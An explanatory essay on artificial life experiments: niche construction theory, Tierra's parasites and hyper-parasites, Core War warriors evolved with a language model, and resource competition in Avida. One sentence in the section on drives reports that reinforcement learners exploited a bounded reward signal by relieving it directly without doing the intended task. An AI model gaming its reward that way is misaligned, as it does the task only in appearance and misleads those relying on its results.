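# What artificial life experiments show about agents that keep reshaping their environments

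## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in software and other artificial systems. The International Society for Artificial Life sorts most of the field by material: wet artificial life uses chemicals, hard artificial life uses robots and other hardware, and soft artificial life runs as software. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* dates the first formal model to 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to understand how a system can copy itself, so he worked with Stanislaw Ulam on a self-replicating design in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change state by a fixed rule.

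Since the early 1990s, researchers have built software worlds in which programs or simulated creatures survive, copy themselves and alter their surroundings. Many of these worlds have no set task and run until the experimenter switches them off. Researchers can use them to study what agents do to their surroundings when their activity has no built-in end. The agents might keep restructuring their surroundings, each change building on the last, and crowd out whatever else lived there. They might also make a few early changes and then have little further effect, which would raise the question of what stopped them.

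### Evolution inside a computer

Digital evolution is the evolution of programs that copy themselves with errors and compete inside a computer. Like all evolution, it needs variation, heredity and selection. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) describes how Avida, probably the most popular platform, provides all three simply. Each organism is a short program that copies its own instructions, one at a time, into an offspring. Each copied instruction has a small chance of changing into a different one, which creates variation. The offspring runs and copies the altered program, so the change is heritable. The offspring is placed in a neighbouring cell of a grid, where it overwrites any program already there. Programs that copy themselves quickly are more likely to reproduce before a neighbour overwrites them, so they leave more descendants. Experimenters can add bonuses for performing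 particular computations, but competition for space produces selection even without them.

Engineers who use evolution to optimise designs score them with a fitness function, a rule fixed in advance. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* describes how this function guides the population towards a peak, where it generally stays. Programs that compete for memory or processor time have no such peak, because how well each one does depends on its competitors, which keep changing.

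Software also makes evolution fast enough to watch. Most digital systems go through 2,000 generations in less than an hour, while bacteria in a laboratory take nearly a year.

### How organisms and their surroundings change each other

Real organisms change their environments, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Biologists call this niche construction when it alters the selection acting on those organisms or on others. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) uses the beaver as an example. A beaver's dam creates a lake, and life in and around the lake changes which traits serve a beaver well, from social behaviour to disease resistance. The dam, lake and lodge can also outlast the beavers that made them, so later beavers grow up in surroundings they did not build. The changed environment that one generation leaves to the next is called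 ecological inheritance. A change does not have to be useful, or even an adaptation, to count as niche construction. Laland and colleagues allow that the beaver's dung, as well as its dam, may turn out to have evolutionary effects.

Everything an organism does changes its environment a little, so the term "niche construction" needs a threshold. Laland and colleagues give three criteria: the organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, the modification must influence selection on some recipient, and at least one recipient population must evolve in response. The first two are enough for niche construction, and the third tests whether evolution followed from it. In a simulation, a creature can easily meet the first criterion without the others, for example by covering its world with litter that affects no creature.

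The biologist Richard Lewontin put the two-way traffic into a pair of equations in 1983. With $O$ for the state of the organisms and $E$ for the state of the environment, they read

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(O,E).$$

*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) explains that the classic picture leaves $O$ out of the second equation, so the environment changes independently of the organisms, and they adapt to it. Lewontin conceded that modern biology could not have made its progress without this simplification, but he thought it had become a barrier.

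Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, give a version that shows more of the working parts:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left[f_i(x,e) - \bar f(x,e)\right], \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = g(e) + h(x,\phi).$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, $f_i$ is that type's fitness in environment $e$, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. A type spreads when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. The change in the environment is the sum of its own dynamics $g$, such as decay or regrowth, and the organisms' effect $h$, which depends on the mix of types and their traits $\phi$.

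A simple case shows what the second equation can do. Suppose that the surroundings, left alone, drift back towards a natural state $e_0$ at a rate $k$ times the gap, while the organisms push steadily with strength $H$. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k(e - e_0) + H,$$

and the environment settles at $e_0 + H/k$. The organisms never stop working, yet the change levels off, because decay eventually undoes their work as fast as they do it. If they die out, the gap closes again, halving in every period of length $(\ln 2)/k$. When that period is long compared with a lifetime, the next generation inherits most of the change. Only when $k$ is zero, so that nothing erodes the work, does a steady push go on accumulating without limit.

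Real organisms seldom exert a steady pressure on their environment, because the changes they make affect their own numbers. Svensson (2017), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, distinguishes self-limiting from self-reinforcing feedback. If a type does worse as it becomes common, rare types have an advantage and several can coexist. A type that does better as it becomes common tends to take over locally. Organisms can also put a great deal of work into keeping their environment as it is. A University of St Andrews guide to the subject uses the term counteractive niche construction for behaviour that reverses or neutralises an earlier change in the environment. A beaver plugging a breach in its dam would count.

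Biologists argue over how much of this is new. Svensson holds that they have long recognised such feedback and built it into their models. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, accept that organisms and environments affect each other but insist that only organisms adapt. The dispute is more about evolutionary theory than about the facts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, few researchers would deny that organisms actively change their environments, and the experiments can be understood on that basis alone. Fromhage and Houston's point is still useful because a pond has no fitness, so any resistance to change has to come from its physics or from the other organisms living in it.

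### Three meanings of "no endpoint"

An endpoint is a condition, such as a completed task or an elapsed time, after which an agent stops acting. Someone who says a system has no endpoint may mean that the process never halts, that the agent has no state in which it is finished, or that the agent can always further its goal by doing more. People easily confuse these meanings, which can lead them to draw an alarming conclusion about agents from a plain fact about evolution.

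Whether a process halts depends on how someone has set it up. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by rewarding them, distinguish episodic from continuing tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) explains that in an episodic task, the agent interacts with its environment in separate episodes, and the environment returns to an initial state after each. In a continuing task the interaction goes on, as in managing an inventory, where nobody can reset the environment.

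A reset returns a simulated world to its starting state, erasing whatever agents have done to it, though the agents may keep everything they have learned. An endpoint instead stops the agent and leaves its effects in place. An agent cannot build up changes over a longer period than the time between resets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that even EARL, a testbed designed to study learning with little outside intervention, still returns its agents to initial conditions from time to time.

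An agent can lack a finished state without wanting anything. For example, a program that restarts its copying loop after every copy is never done, though it contains no goal. An animal that eats, stops, and is hungry again by evening also has no finished state.

The animal's hunger is a goal that it can satisfy, at least for a while. Models of such behaviour use the idea of a drive, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes as the mismatch between an animal's current internal state and a stable one. Suppose that the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, $r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

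$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = D_0 - D_T \le D_0,$$

since a drive cannot fall below zero. As *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) puts the result, an agent cannot collect more relief than it began without. An agent that earns a point for every brick it lays faces no such ceiling. A ceiling does not make a goal safe in every respect, though. The same experiments found, across several tasks, that learners exploited a bounded signal by relieving it directly, without doing the job it was there to encourage.

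Evolution can continue indefinitely without any organism having a goal that always rewards more. Selection often requires only that an organism meet a threshold. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes open-ended algorithms built on a minimal criterion, under which an individual is either viable or not and gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. A beaver that stops building once its dam holds can leave many descendants, and they can fill a river system. The population spreads through reproduction, so no single beaver needs an unlimited appetite for dams. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a population's growth that its members are maximising something, or to assume that a population will stay small because its members are easily satisfied.

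An open-ended system is meant to keep producing new forms or behaviour without reaching a final state. In a 1999 definition quoted in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), Taylor describes components that keep evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) uses the idea of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in upper bound on diversity or complexity. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) drops the requirement of evolution and counts a system as open-ended if its products are increasingly novel and increasingly learnable for an observer. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), the criterion is whether continued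 improvement requires useful information at a rate that never dwindles to zero.

None of these definitions measures how much of its surroundings a system alters. A program that fills all available memory with identical copies of itself transforms its world but is not open-ended. Open-ended evolution may still require organisms to alter their surroundings. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014 that it requires, among other conditions, that evolving individuals create new opportunities to meet the minimal criterion for reproducing, which comes close to requiring niche construction. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, also thinks that variation, heredity and selection are not enough to keep evolution from stagnating, but would add fission, fusion and cooperation.

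### What to ask of each experiment

To tell whether changes to the environment accumulated, leveled off or reversed, one needs to measure the environment itself for long enough to detect decay or regrowth. Constant activity is not sufficient evidence, as the decay equation showed, and neither is a large change early in a run.

Displacement means one kind of entity reducing or eliminating another, locally or everywhere, by taking its space or resources or by making its habitat unusable. An Avida program that overwrites its neighbour has displaced it from one cell, but the neighbour's relatives may be thriving elsewhere on the grid. Population shares can mislead because the $x_i$ in the equations above add up to one, so a type's share can fall while its numbers grow. Counts of survivors and a map of where they live are better evidence of displacement.

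Some limits on an outcome, such as rivals, scarce resources and decay, belong to the world under study. Others, such as a reset or a cap on population size, are rules the designer chose, and a similar system without them might behave quite differently. Sometimes a run stops only because the experimenter ran out of computing time, and then nobody has found a limit.

Software makes it easy to include a good control group in an experiment. Experimenters can turn off mutation and leave the ecology running, or turn off interactions and leave evolution running. The International Society for Artificial Life also describes "shadow runs", which pair each evolving world with a copy that lacks adaptive dynamics, so that researchers can subtract the novelty that would have appeared without adaptation. For niche construction, the ideal control has organisms perform the actions that would normally change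 their environment, and use the resources those actions require, while the environment stays unchanged.

Sharma (2026) ran this comparison in *Genesis*, a platform with no fitness function. In an earlier experiment on the platform, 7 of 12 runs sustained evolutionary activity for 10,000 generations, but the agents' complexity plateaued in all seven. Sharma wanted to know whether complexity would rise past that plateau if agents could modify their environment. The new experiment let agents secrete a chemical into the surrounding three-by-three block of cells, with a half-life longer than an agent's life. In ten runs the secretion worked normally. In ten sham runs the agents spent the energy to secrete it, but the chemical never appeared. Each run lasted 50,000 generations.

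The average level of the chemical was 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs, so the agents did alter their world. The complexity of their action sequences was 0.068 in both groups, and the complexity of their bodies and behaviour scored zero in both. Sharma concludes that niche construction alone does not break the plateau. A narrower reading seems safer, because the agents' behaviour did not respond to the chemical at all. By the criteria that Laland and colleagues set out, the agents modified their environment but showed no evolutionary response to the change. A difference would also have been hard to detect on a measure where both groups scored zero. The sham runs were still useful, because without them one could easily have attributed the agents' other behaviour to the chemical building up in the real runs.

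## Tierra and Core War: programs competing for shared memory

The agents in Sharma's experiment were surrounded by a chemical they had made, but it didn't affect them. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first digital evolution systems, at the University of Delaware. A program's surroundings in Tierra always affect it because they consist almost entirely of other programs.

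### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, usually holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of the soup and has its own simulated processor. Only the program that owns a block can write to it, but any program can read or run the code there. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares this write protection to a cell membrane. He thought programs needed it because in games without it, such as Core War, they destroy one another on contact.

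Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. It does nothing but copy itself. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. Then it requests a free block of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and issues a command that gives the copy its own processor. It then requests another block and makes another copy, in an endless loop. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once.

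The markers matter because of how jumps work in Tierra. In most machine languages, a jump instruction sends the processor to a numbered address, but in Tierra it comes with a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the processor goes to the nearest place in memory with the complementary pattern. Ray usually limited the search to 200 to 400 instructions in either direction, but he let it extend beyond the program's own block.

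Programs take turns on the real processor in a circular queue. If every turn has the same length, short programs have an advantage, since they can finish a copy in fewer turns. Ray could remove that advantage by making turns proportional to program length, or reverse it by giving long programs more than a proportional share of time.

When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs from the top of a second queue. Newborn programs join this queue at the bottom and rise as those above them die. Errors push a program up faster, so badly flawed programs tend to die young, but even a sound one becomes more likely to die as it ages. The reaper takes away the program's processor and its claim to its block of memory, but the dead code stays in the soup until another program writes over it.

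Tierra introduces mutations in several ways. It flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally executes an instruction wrongly, so that adding one adds two or nothing. Random changes like these almost always break ordinary machine code. Ray avoided this problem by designing a language with only 32 instructions. He calculated that some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have about $10^{11}$, counting the numbers attached to each instruction.

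### From the ancestor to parasites and cheaters

The ancestor and its descendants fill the soup with about 375 programs by the time the system has executed 400,000 instructions. Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one kind to a single flipped bit, which changes the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine from 1100 to 1110, the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring has no copying routine.

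The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone. If an ancestor is within search range, the short program's processor finds and runs the ancestor's copying routine, producing another 45-instruction program. The host loses nothing directly, but it has to compete for space with a program that, according to Ray (1996), in *parasites*, can replicate almost twice as fast because it has only about half as much to copy.

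Some hosts of 79 instructions resist these parasites. When Ray put a parasite in a soup between two such hosts, its descendants multiplied a little and soon died out. According to an account of Tierra in the Ars Electronica festival archive, a program normally keeps a record of its size and location in its processor. A resistant host's code fails to preserve that record, so a parasite that runs the code loses the record of what to copy. The host can still reproduce because it measures itself again before every copy. The ancestor executes 839 instructions per copy when it measures itself and 813 when it doesn't, which suggests that measuring adds about 3%.

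*immunity* (Ray, 1996) shows four snapshots of a soup going through this change. Ordinary hosts are common at first, then parasites become common and hosts rare. Resistant hosts then spread and confine the parasites to one end of the memory. In the last snapshot, resistant hosts dominate the memory and the parasites are nearly extinct.

Parasites of 51 instructions, descended directly from the 45-instruction kind, sometimes invaded soups full of resistant hosts. In a test, one of them settled into a stable cycle with the hosts, while 14 other variants of the same length failed to invade. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, says that parasites can overcome this resistance by measuring themselves before each copy, as the hosts do.

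Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One of them has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs this hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine doesn't return control to the parasite. It sends the parasite's processor into the hyper-parasite's reproductive loop, where the code replaces the parasite's stored size and location with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drives the parasites extinct and leaves a community of closely related programs.

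Among those relatives, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups. A 61-instruction type jumped to a marker at the end of a similar neighbour, and execution then continued into the beginning of the program that had jumped. Relying on neighbours let these programs use shorter markers and become 24% smaller than the ancestor, but it also left a gap between programs where control passed from one to the next. Cheaters of 27 instructions invaded by occupying that gap and capturing the processor as control passed through it.

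The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray had given the ancestor only the ability to copy itself, and he told the University of Delaware Messenger that "innovation was the surprising thing".

### Other programs as the environment

Ray found that most of the evolution in Tierra consisted of programs adapting to other programs. The non-living part of the environment, where processor time arrives at a steady rate and one stretch of memory is as good as another, would on its own favour little besides programs that copy themselves more efficiently. But a 45-instruction parasite can use the copying routine of a program within reach, and a hyper-parasite can exploit parasites within reach. Each new type therefore changed what the others needed to survive.

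This arguably counts as niche construction by the criteria of Laland and colleagues, since the programs alter conditions for one another, the alteration affects selection, and the recipients evolve. But it is hard to distinguish from ordinary coevolution, in which species adapt to each other. The only non-living thing a Tierran program leaves behind is its dead code. Parasites apparently cannot distinguish live code from dead, and Ray thinks this may lead them to scramble genomes by moving pieces of code between programs. The memory is always mostly full, though, so other programs have many chances to overwrite the dead code.

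### Why parasites do not eliminate their hosts

To study the ecology without evolution, Ray set the mutation rate to zero. Hosts and parasites then rose and fell in cycles of the kind that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra described in the 1920s. In the standard equations, with $H$ hosts and $P$ parasites,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - bHP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = cHP - mP.$$

Parasites increase only while $cH$ exceeds their death rate $m$, so they decline once the number of hosts falls below $m/c$. The hosts recover when few enough parasites are left. In Tierra, parasites can search only a limited distance for a copying routine, so most find none when hosts are scarce. Their failed searches count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue, and their deaths free space for hosts. The equations treat populations as continuous quantities, but a soup contains only a few hundred programs, so chance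 could in principle end a cycle. Ray nevertheless found that ancestors and 45-instruction parasites coexisted indefinitely.

A hyper-parasite uses parasites when they are present, but it can also copy itself without them. A program that depends on its victims becomes rarer as it uses them up. A hyper-parasite doesn't have this limit, so it can wipe out the parasites.

Programs that did not depend on each other could also displace one another if one was efficient enough. In contests that favoured small size, types of 79 and 80 instructions settled into a stable cycle. The 79-instruction type won outright against a 93-instruction type after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction type that needed about 40% more work than normal to copy itself disappeared in less than a million executed instructions.

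Parasites could protect diversity. Ray started a soup with 20 host types of different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 15 host types survived. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, which keeps a few strong competitors from taking over. He ran each version once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

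In longer runs with mutation, displacement came in bursts. Ray measured diversity as $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the share of the soup that each genotype occupies. Diversity rose quickly to a steady level and then drifted slowly upwards, with occasional sharp drops. These drops usually came when a very successful new type, often a parasite that had evaded its hosts' defences, drove others extinct. No outside disturbance caused them. The new type's descendants then diversified until diversity recovered, but the extinct types did not return. Diversity can therefore stay steady over a long run even though many types have been permanently displaced.

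### Where the improvement stopped

Tierra's best-known number comes from a separate set of runs, in which Ray favoured short programs and varied the mutation rate. The ancestor's descendants shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and the cost of a first copy fell from 839 processor cycles to 146. These short programs were not parasites and could copy themselves unaided. The 5.75-fold gain has two parts:

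$$\frac{839}{146} = \frac{80}{22} \times \frac{839/80}{146/22} \approx 3.64 \times 1.58.$$

Most of the gain in copying efficiency came from programs having less to copy, and the rest from doing less work per instruction copied. Evolution was fastest when copying mutations affected about one program in four per generation. At higher rates whole communities sometimes died out, and at somewhat lower rates more kinds of program coexisted.

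In each run, programs stopped shrinking at a certain length, however long Ray let the run continue. Some runs stopped at 22 instructions, others at 27 or 30. The 27-instruction programs were clearly not the best possible design, but no small change would get them there. In runs where the rules favoured neither short nor long programs, programs stayed around 80 to 90 instructions long for hundreds of millions of steps, then grew to roughly 400 to 800 within a million or two. Ray saw no major shift after that, but the longest of these runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions, so it is less clear that they had reached a limit.

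In a run of 15 billion instructions, each program received processor time in proportion to the size of its memory block. One program that appeared in this run was 36 instructions long but requested a block of 72, which doubled its processor time. It had no goal of acquiring resources. A mutation that doubled the request, together with changes that made the copying loop work with the wrong length, spread because the allocation rule rewarded large blocks.

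### Core War and Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the goal is to displace rival programs. Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, and a simulator places them in a shared circular memory and runs one instruction from each in turn. Any warrior can write anywhere in that memory. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* explains that a warrior attacks by writing invalid instructions into memory that its opponent occupies, so that the opponent crashes when it tries to execute them. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" blindly, some scan for the enemy first, and others keep copying themselves so that they are hard to kill. Coding Horror's *Core War* notes that a warrior can also defend itself by repairing damage or moving out of the way.

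Researchers had evolved warriors by random mutation before, but had mostly succeeded only in small memories. Redcode is the kind of brittle language that Ray avoided, and few random changes to a warrior leave it working. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which was trained on enough code to suggest changes that have some chance of working. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

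The algorithm begins with one warrior, $w_0$. In each round it searches for a new warrior that does as well as possible against the earlier ones:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \bar F(w, C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{w_t\}.$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of opponents in round $t$, which at first contains only $w_0$, and $\bar F$ is a warrior's average score over battles with random starting positions.

Within a round, the algorithm keeps an archive of candidate warriors, sorted into cells by how many threads they launch and how much memory they touch. A thread is a separate point of execution, and a warrior survives while any of its threads is running. The algorithm picks a candidate at random, asks the language model to improve it, and tests the result in simulated battles. The new version is stored in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score. Keeping one candidate per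 cell preserves different styles of fighting, and performance fell when the researchers removed this feature. At the end of the round, the best warrior is added to the list of opponents and stays fixed in later rounds.

The score for warrior $i$ in a battle of $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps is

$$\text{Fitness}_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)},$$

where $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. At every step, the surviving warriors divide a fixed amount between them. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, it earns 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, for a total of 1.5, while the loser gets 0.5. The killer would have survived just as long without killing, so the extra half point is purely a reward for removing a competitor.

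Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of them on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts produced a set of warriors that together beat 22.1%. The evolved specialists together beat 89.1%, and beat or tied 96.3%. On its own, the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had apparently found a weakness in one opponent.

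The main experiment used 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In the full version, each run lasted 20 rounds, which produced 1,920 archives in total. The researchers also varied the length of the history, meaning how many past champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest one up to ten. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used as opponents. Champions from later rounds beat or tied more of these warriors, whatever the length of the history. One evolved warrior beat 80.13% of them outright. Longer histories produced fewer rock-paper-scissors loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with 77% fewer at a history of ten than at a history of one.

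The 96 runs also grew more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues represented a warrior's behaviour as its list of scores against the human-written opponents, and these lists varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The source code, which they compared using a text-embedding model, did not become more alike. They compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve the same solution, such as eyes. The tendency was weak and visible only across many runs, and they estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

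Some of the convergence may also have less interesting explanations. Warriors that beat nearly every opponent have similar lists of scores however they fight, so variation in the scores would tend to shrink as the warriors improved. All 96 runs also used the same language model, whose habits may have mattered more as the influence of the starting warrior faded. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, provide some evidence that models have such habits. They ran the same algorithm with four newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and let the searches exchange champions. For about the same number of model calls, the mixed group filled 80.6% of the archive's cells, while a single model filled 63.0% and four copies of one model filled 59.0%. The mixed group's best average score was also higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6's champions beat or tied 85% of human-written warriors when the model worked in the mixed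 group and 77.5% when it worked alone, although the variation between runs was about as large as that difference.

### Displacement as a by-product and as a goal

A Tierran program cannot write over a living neighbour, but it can displace others by copying itself. When copies fill the shared memory, a routine called the reaper kills programs, selecting them by age and errors. With unlimited memory, the reaper would never start, and programs could multiply without displacing others. Hyper-parasites could still capture other programs' processors, but most displacement in Tierra depends on memory being scarce.

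Warriors in Digital Red Queen fight because the researchers selected them for winning, not because they lack space. Each starts with at most 100 instructions in a memory that holds 8,000, so two of them initially occupy no more than 2.5% of it and could run side by side for the whole battle. More memory might make opponents harder to find, but warriors would still be rewarded for crashing them.

Once its last opponent has crashed, a warrior receives the maximum reward at every remaining step just by continuing to run, and it gains nothing from changing the memory further. That may help explain why, on average across the archives, the most successful warriors launched many threads and touched relatively little of the memory. Covering a lot of memory mainly helped warriors with few threads. The averages are rough because the scores came from battles against different opponents, but they suggest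 that programs can be very good at eliminating others without changing much of their environment.

In Tierra, a genotype that dies out is gone from the soup unless mutation recreates it. Digital Red Queen keeps every champion and can bring it back as an opponent in later rounds, even if newer warriors have crashed it many times. Because its champions cannot go permanently extinct, the experiment measures how well warriors displace their opponents, but not how displacement affects a population over the long term.

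### What a closed memory and a fixed instruction set rule out

Tierra's programs can rearrange the contents of the soup, but they cannot enlarge it, change the reaper's rules or add instructions to the language. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions, and Ray described the growth as apparently open-ended. But a program needs room for itself and its copy, so in a soup of the usual 60,000 instructions, no program longer than 30,000 could reproduce.

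The instruction set also affects how programs evolve. Ray compared four sets that differed in how they moved data within the processor. Programs changed gradually in two of them and in sudden jumps in the other two, where they improved more. In another experiment, he added instructions that let a program split its work between processors, and started with an ancestor that used two. Its descendants evolved to use up to 16, the most the system allowed. A plateau in one version of Tierra may therefore reflect the language or a cap that Ray set, so it does not show that self-copying programs in general run out of improvements.

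Core War is also limited because each battle starts in a fresh memory. A warrior's changes to its surroundings disappear before the next battle, so there is no ecological inheritance, and only the researchers' list of champions accumulates.

Neither system could have shown programs acquiring resources beyond their simulated machine, because the programs could not leave it. Both sets of researchers wanted them confined. Ray worried that evolving code on real hardware might produce something like a computer virus that would be hard to eradicate because it kept changing, and Kumar and colleagues count isolation among Core War's advantages. Ray later proposed a much larger world that would run on the spare processing time of thousands of networked computers. The *Network Tierra FAQ* describes the project's aim as a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more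 than 500 million years ago. The programs would still have run on simulated machines, but in surroundings far more varied than 60,000 identical memory slots.

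## Avida and Geb: when competitors coexist and whether change continues

Avida lets experimenters make programs' surroundings more varied without a network of computers, by adding resources one at a time to a much smaller world. The physicist Chris Adami and his students began building it at Caltech in 1993, after he came across Tierra.

### How Avida differs from Tierra

Each Avida program has its own memory and simulated processor, so it cannot borrow a neighbour's copying routine as a Tierran parasite does. Luis Zaman later had to add parasites to Avida. According to the International Society for Artificial Life, these parasites can infect only hosts that perform the same computation as they do, and they usually take 80% of the host's energy. Without parasites, a program harms others mainly by overwriting them with its offspring.

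Avida also rewards programs for computing logical functions. The ancestor can only copy itself. If a descendant reads random binary numbers from its surroundings and outputs the correct result of a logical function of them, its processor runs faster and it reproduces sooner. The language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs have to build every other function from it. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, estimates that a skilled programmer needs at least 19 lines to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, and adds that evolution can do somewhat better. Avida checks only the output, so programs can use any method that works.

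In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami calls these rewards the most important difference from Tierra and compares them to the energy microbes get from chemical reactions. For almost a decade, though, the rewards never ran out. A program received the same bonus for a computation however many others performed it, so programs could change the conditions that selected them only by taking up space.

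### One resource, one winner

According to the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, if two types live in exactly the same way, the one that does it slightly better eventually replaces the other. Suppose one type leaves 1% more offspring per generation. If they start in equal numbers, the ratio between them after 1,000 generations is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000 to one. In a population of a few thousand, the slower-reproducing type would be extinct by then.

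*Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) reports 50 Avida runs with inexhaustible rewards, so only space was limited. The evolved programs in each run were closely related and behaved alike. Fitter mutants appeared from time to time and swept through the whole population, with long quiet periods in between.

In *Evolution of stable ecosystems in populations of digital organisms* (2002), Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria changed the rewards. They tied each computation to a resource that flows into the world at a fixed rate and runs down as programs use it, so a program earns less for a computation when many others perform it too. A snapshot of an evolving population can show two types when one is still replacing the other, so they tested for coexistence by switching off mutation and waiting to see which genotypes remained. Only one type remained when resources were unlimited, but populations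 could split into types that persisted together when there were several limited resources.

### Why being rare becomes an advantage

Imagine 100 programs and two computations, A and B. Each computation has its own resource, which arrives at 100 units per update, Avida's unit of time. The programs that perform a computation share its resource equally, so each receives

$$\text{income per program} = \frac{100}{N},$$

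where $N$ is the number performing it. If 90 programs perform A and 10 perform B, an A program gets about 1.1 units and a B program gets 10. If programs reproduce in proportion to their income, B spreads. Once B passes 50 programs, its income falls below A's and it declines again. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

Now let A programs copy themselves 20% faster than B programs on the same income. The two types reproduce equally fast when

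$$1.2 \times \frac{100}{N_A} = \frac{100}{N_B},$$

which gives about 55 A programs and 45 B programs. The faster type is more common, but it doesn't take over. If both types instead drew on a single pool of 100 units, every program would receive one unit whatever the mix, and A would eliminate B.

The protection also disappears when resources are so plentiful that crowding doesn't reduce how much each program can absorb. Suppose a program can absorb at most 5 units per update, and each resource now arrives at 1,000 units per update. Even if all 100 programs perform A, there are 10 units for each, twice what it can use. A rare B program therefore gains no advantage from its uncrowded resource, and the A programs take over as before.

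### Nine resources and at most six species

Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, tested this with nine resources, one for each of nine logical functions. Each population had 3,000 programs, all descended from an ancestor that could perform none of the functions. Newborns replaced programs chosen at random from the whole population, so a losing type could not survive by being physically separated from its competitors. The researchers ran 25 populations for 400,000 updates at each of seven inflow rates between 0.1 and 100,000 units per update. The average program executes 30 instructions per update.

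Populations held the most species at intermediate inflow rates, averaging about 3.5 at an inflow of 10 and about 3 at inflows of 100 and 1,000. When the inflow was very low, performing a function brought a net loss, so the successful programs performed none. At the highest rate, a single fast-copying specialist dominated. Chow and colleagues never found more than six species in a population. When they doubled the length of the runs at inflows of 0.1 and 10, the number of species levelled off.

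These averages depend on what counts as a species. Avida programs don't mate, so the researchers grouped them by ancestry, counting the mutated genotypes that separate two programs through their last common ancestor. They set the cutoff so that it would find one species in 75% of runs with unlimited resources. It would therefore find two or more in the other 25%, which should also contain only one, so an average slightly above one is weak evidence of coexistence.

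Better evidence comes from a community of six species that evolved at an inflow of 1,000. Chow turned off mutation and reintroduced each species in turn, in small numbers among the other five. The reintroduced species increased every time, and all six tests ended with the same mix. This rules out the possibility that five of the species were slowly dying out. Each species also used more of at least one resource than any other species did.

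Nine specialists never evolved, although they would have divided the resources most completely. Some functions are so easy to add that several species perform them, which leaves fewer unused resources for newcomers. EQU, which checks whether two inputs match, typically appears only when the reward is very high because it is so hard to evolve. Limited resources did not guarantee coexistence. At every inflow rate, at least one run in 50 ended with a single species. In very small populations, chance often eliminated new species before they could establish themselves.

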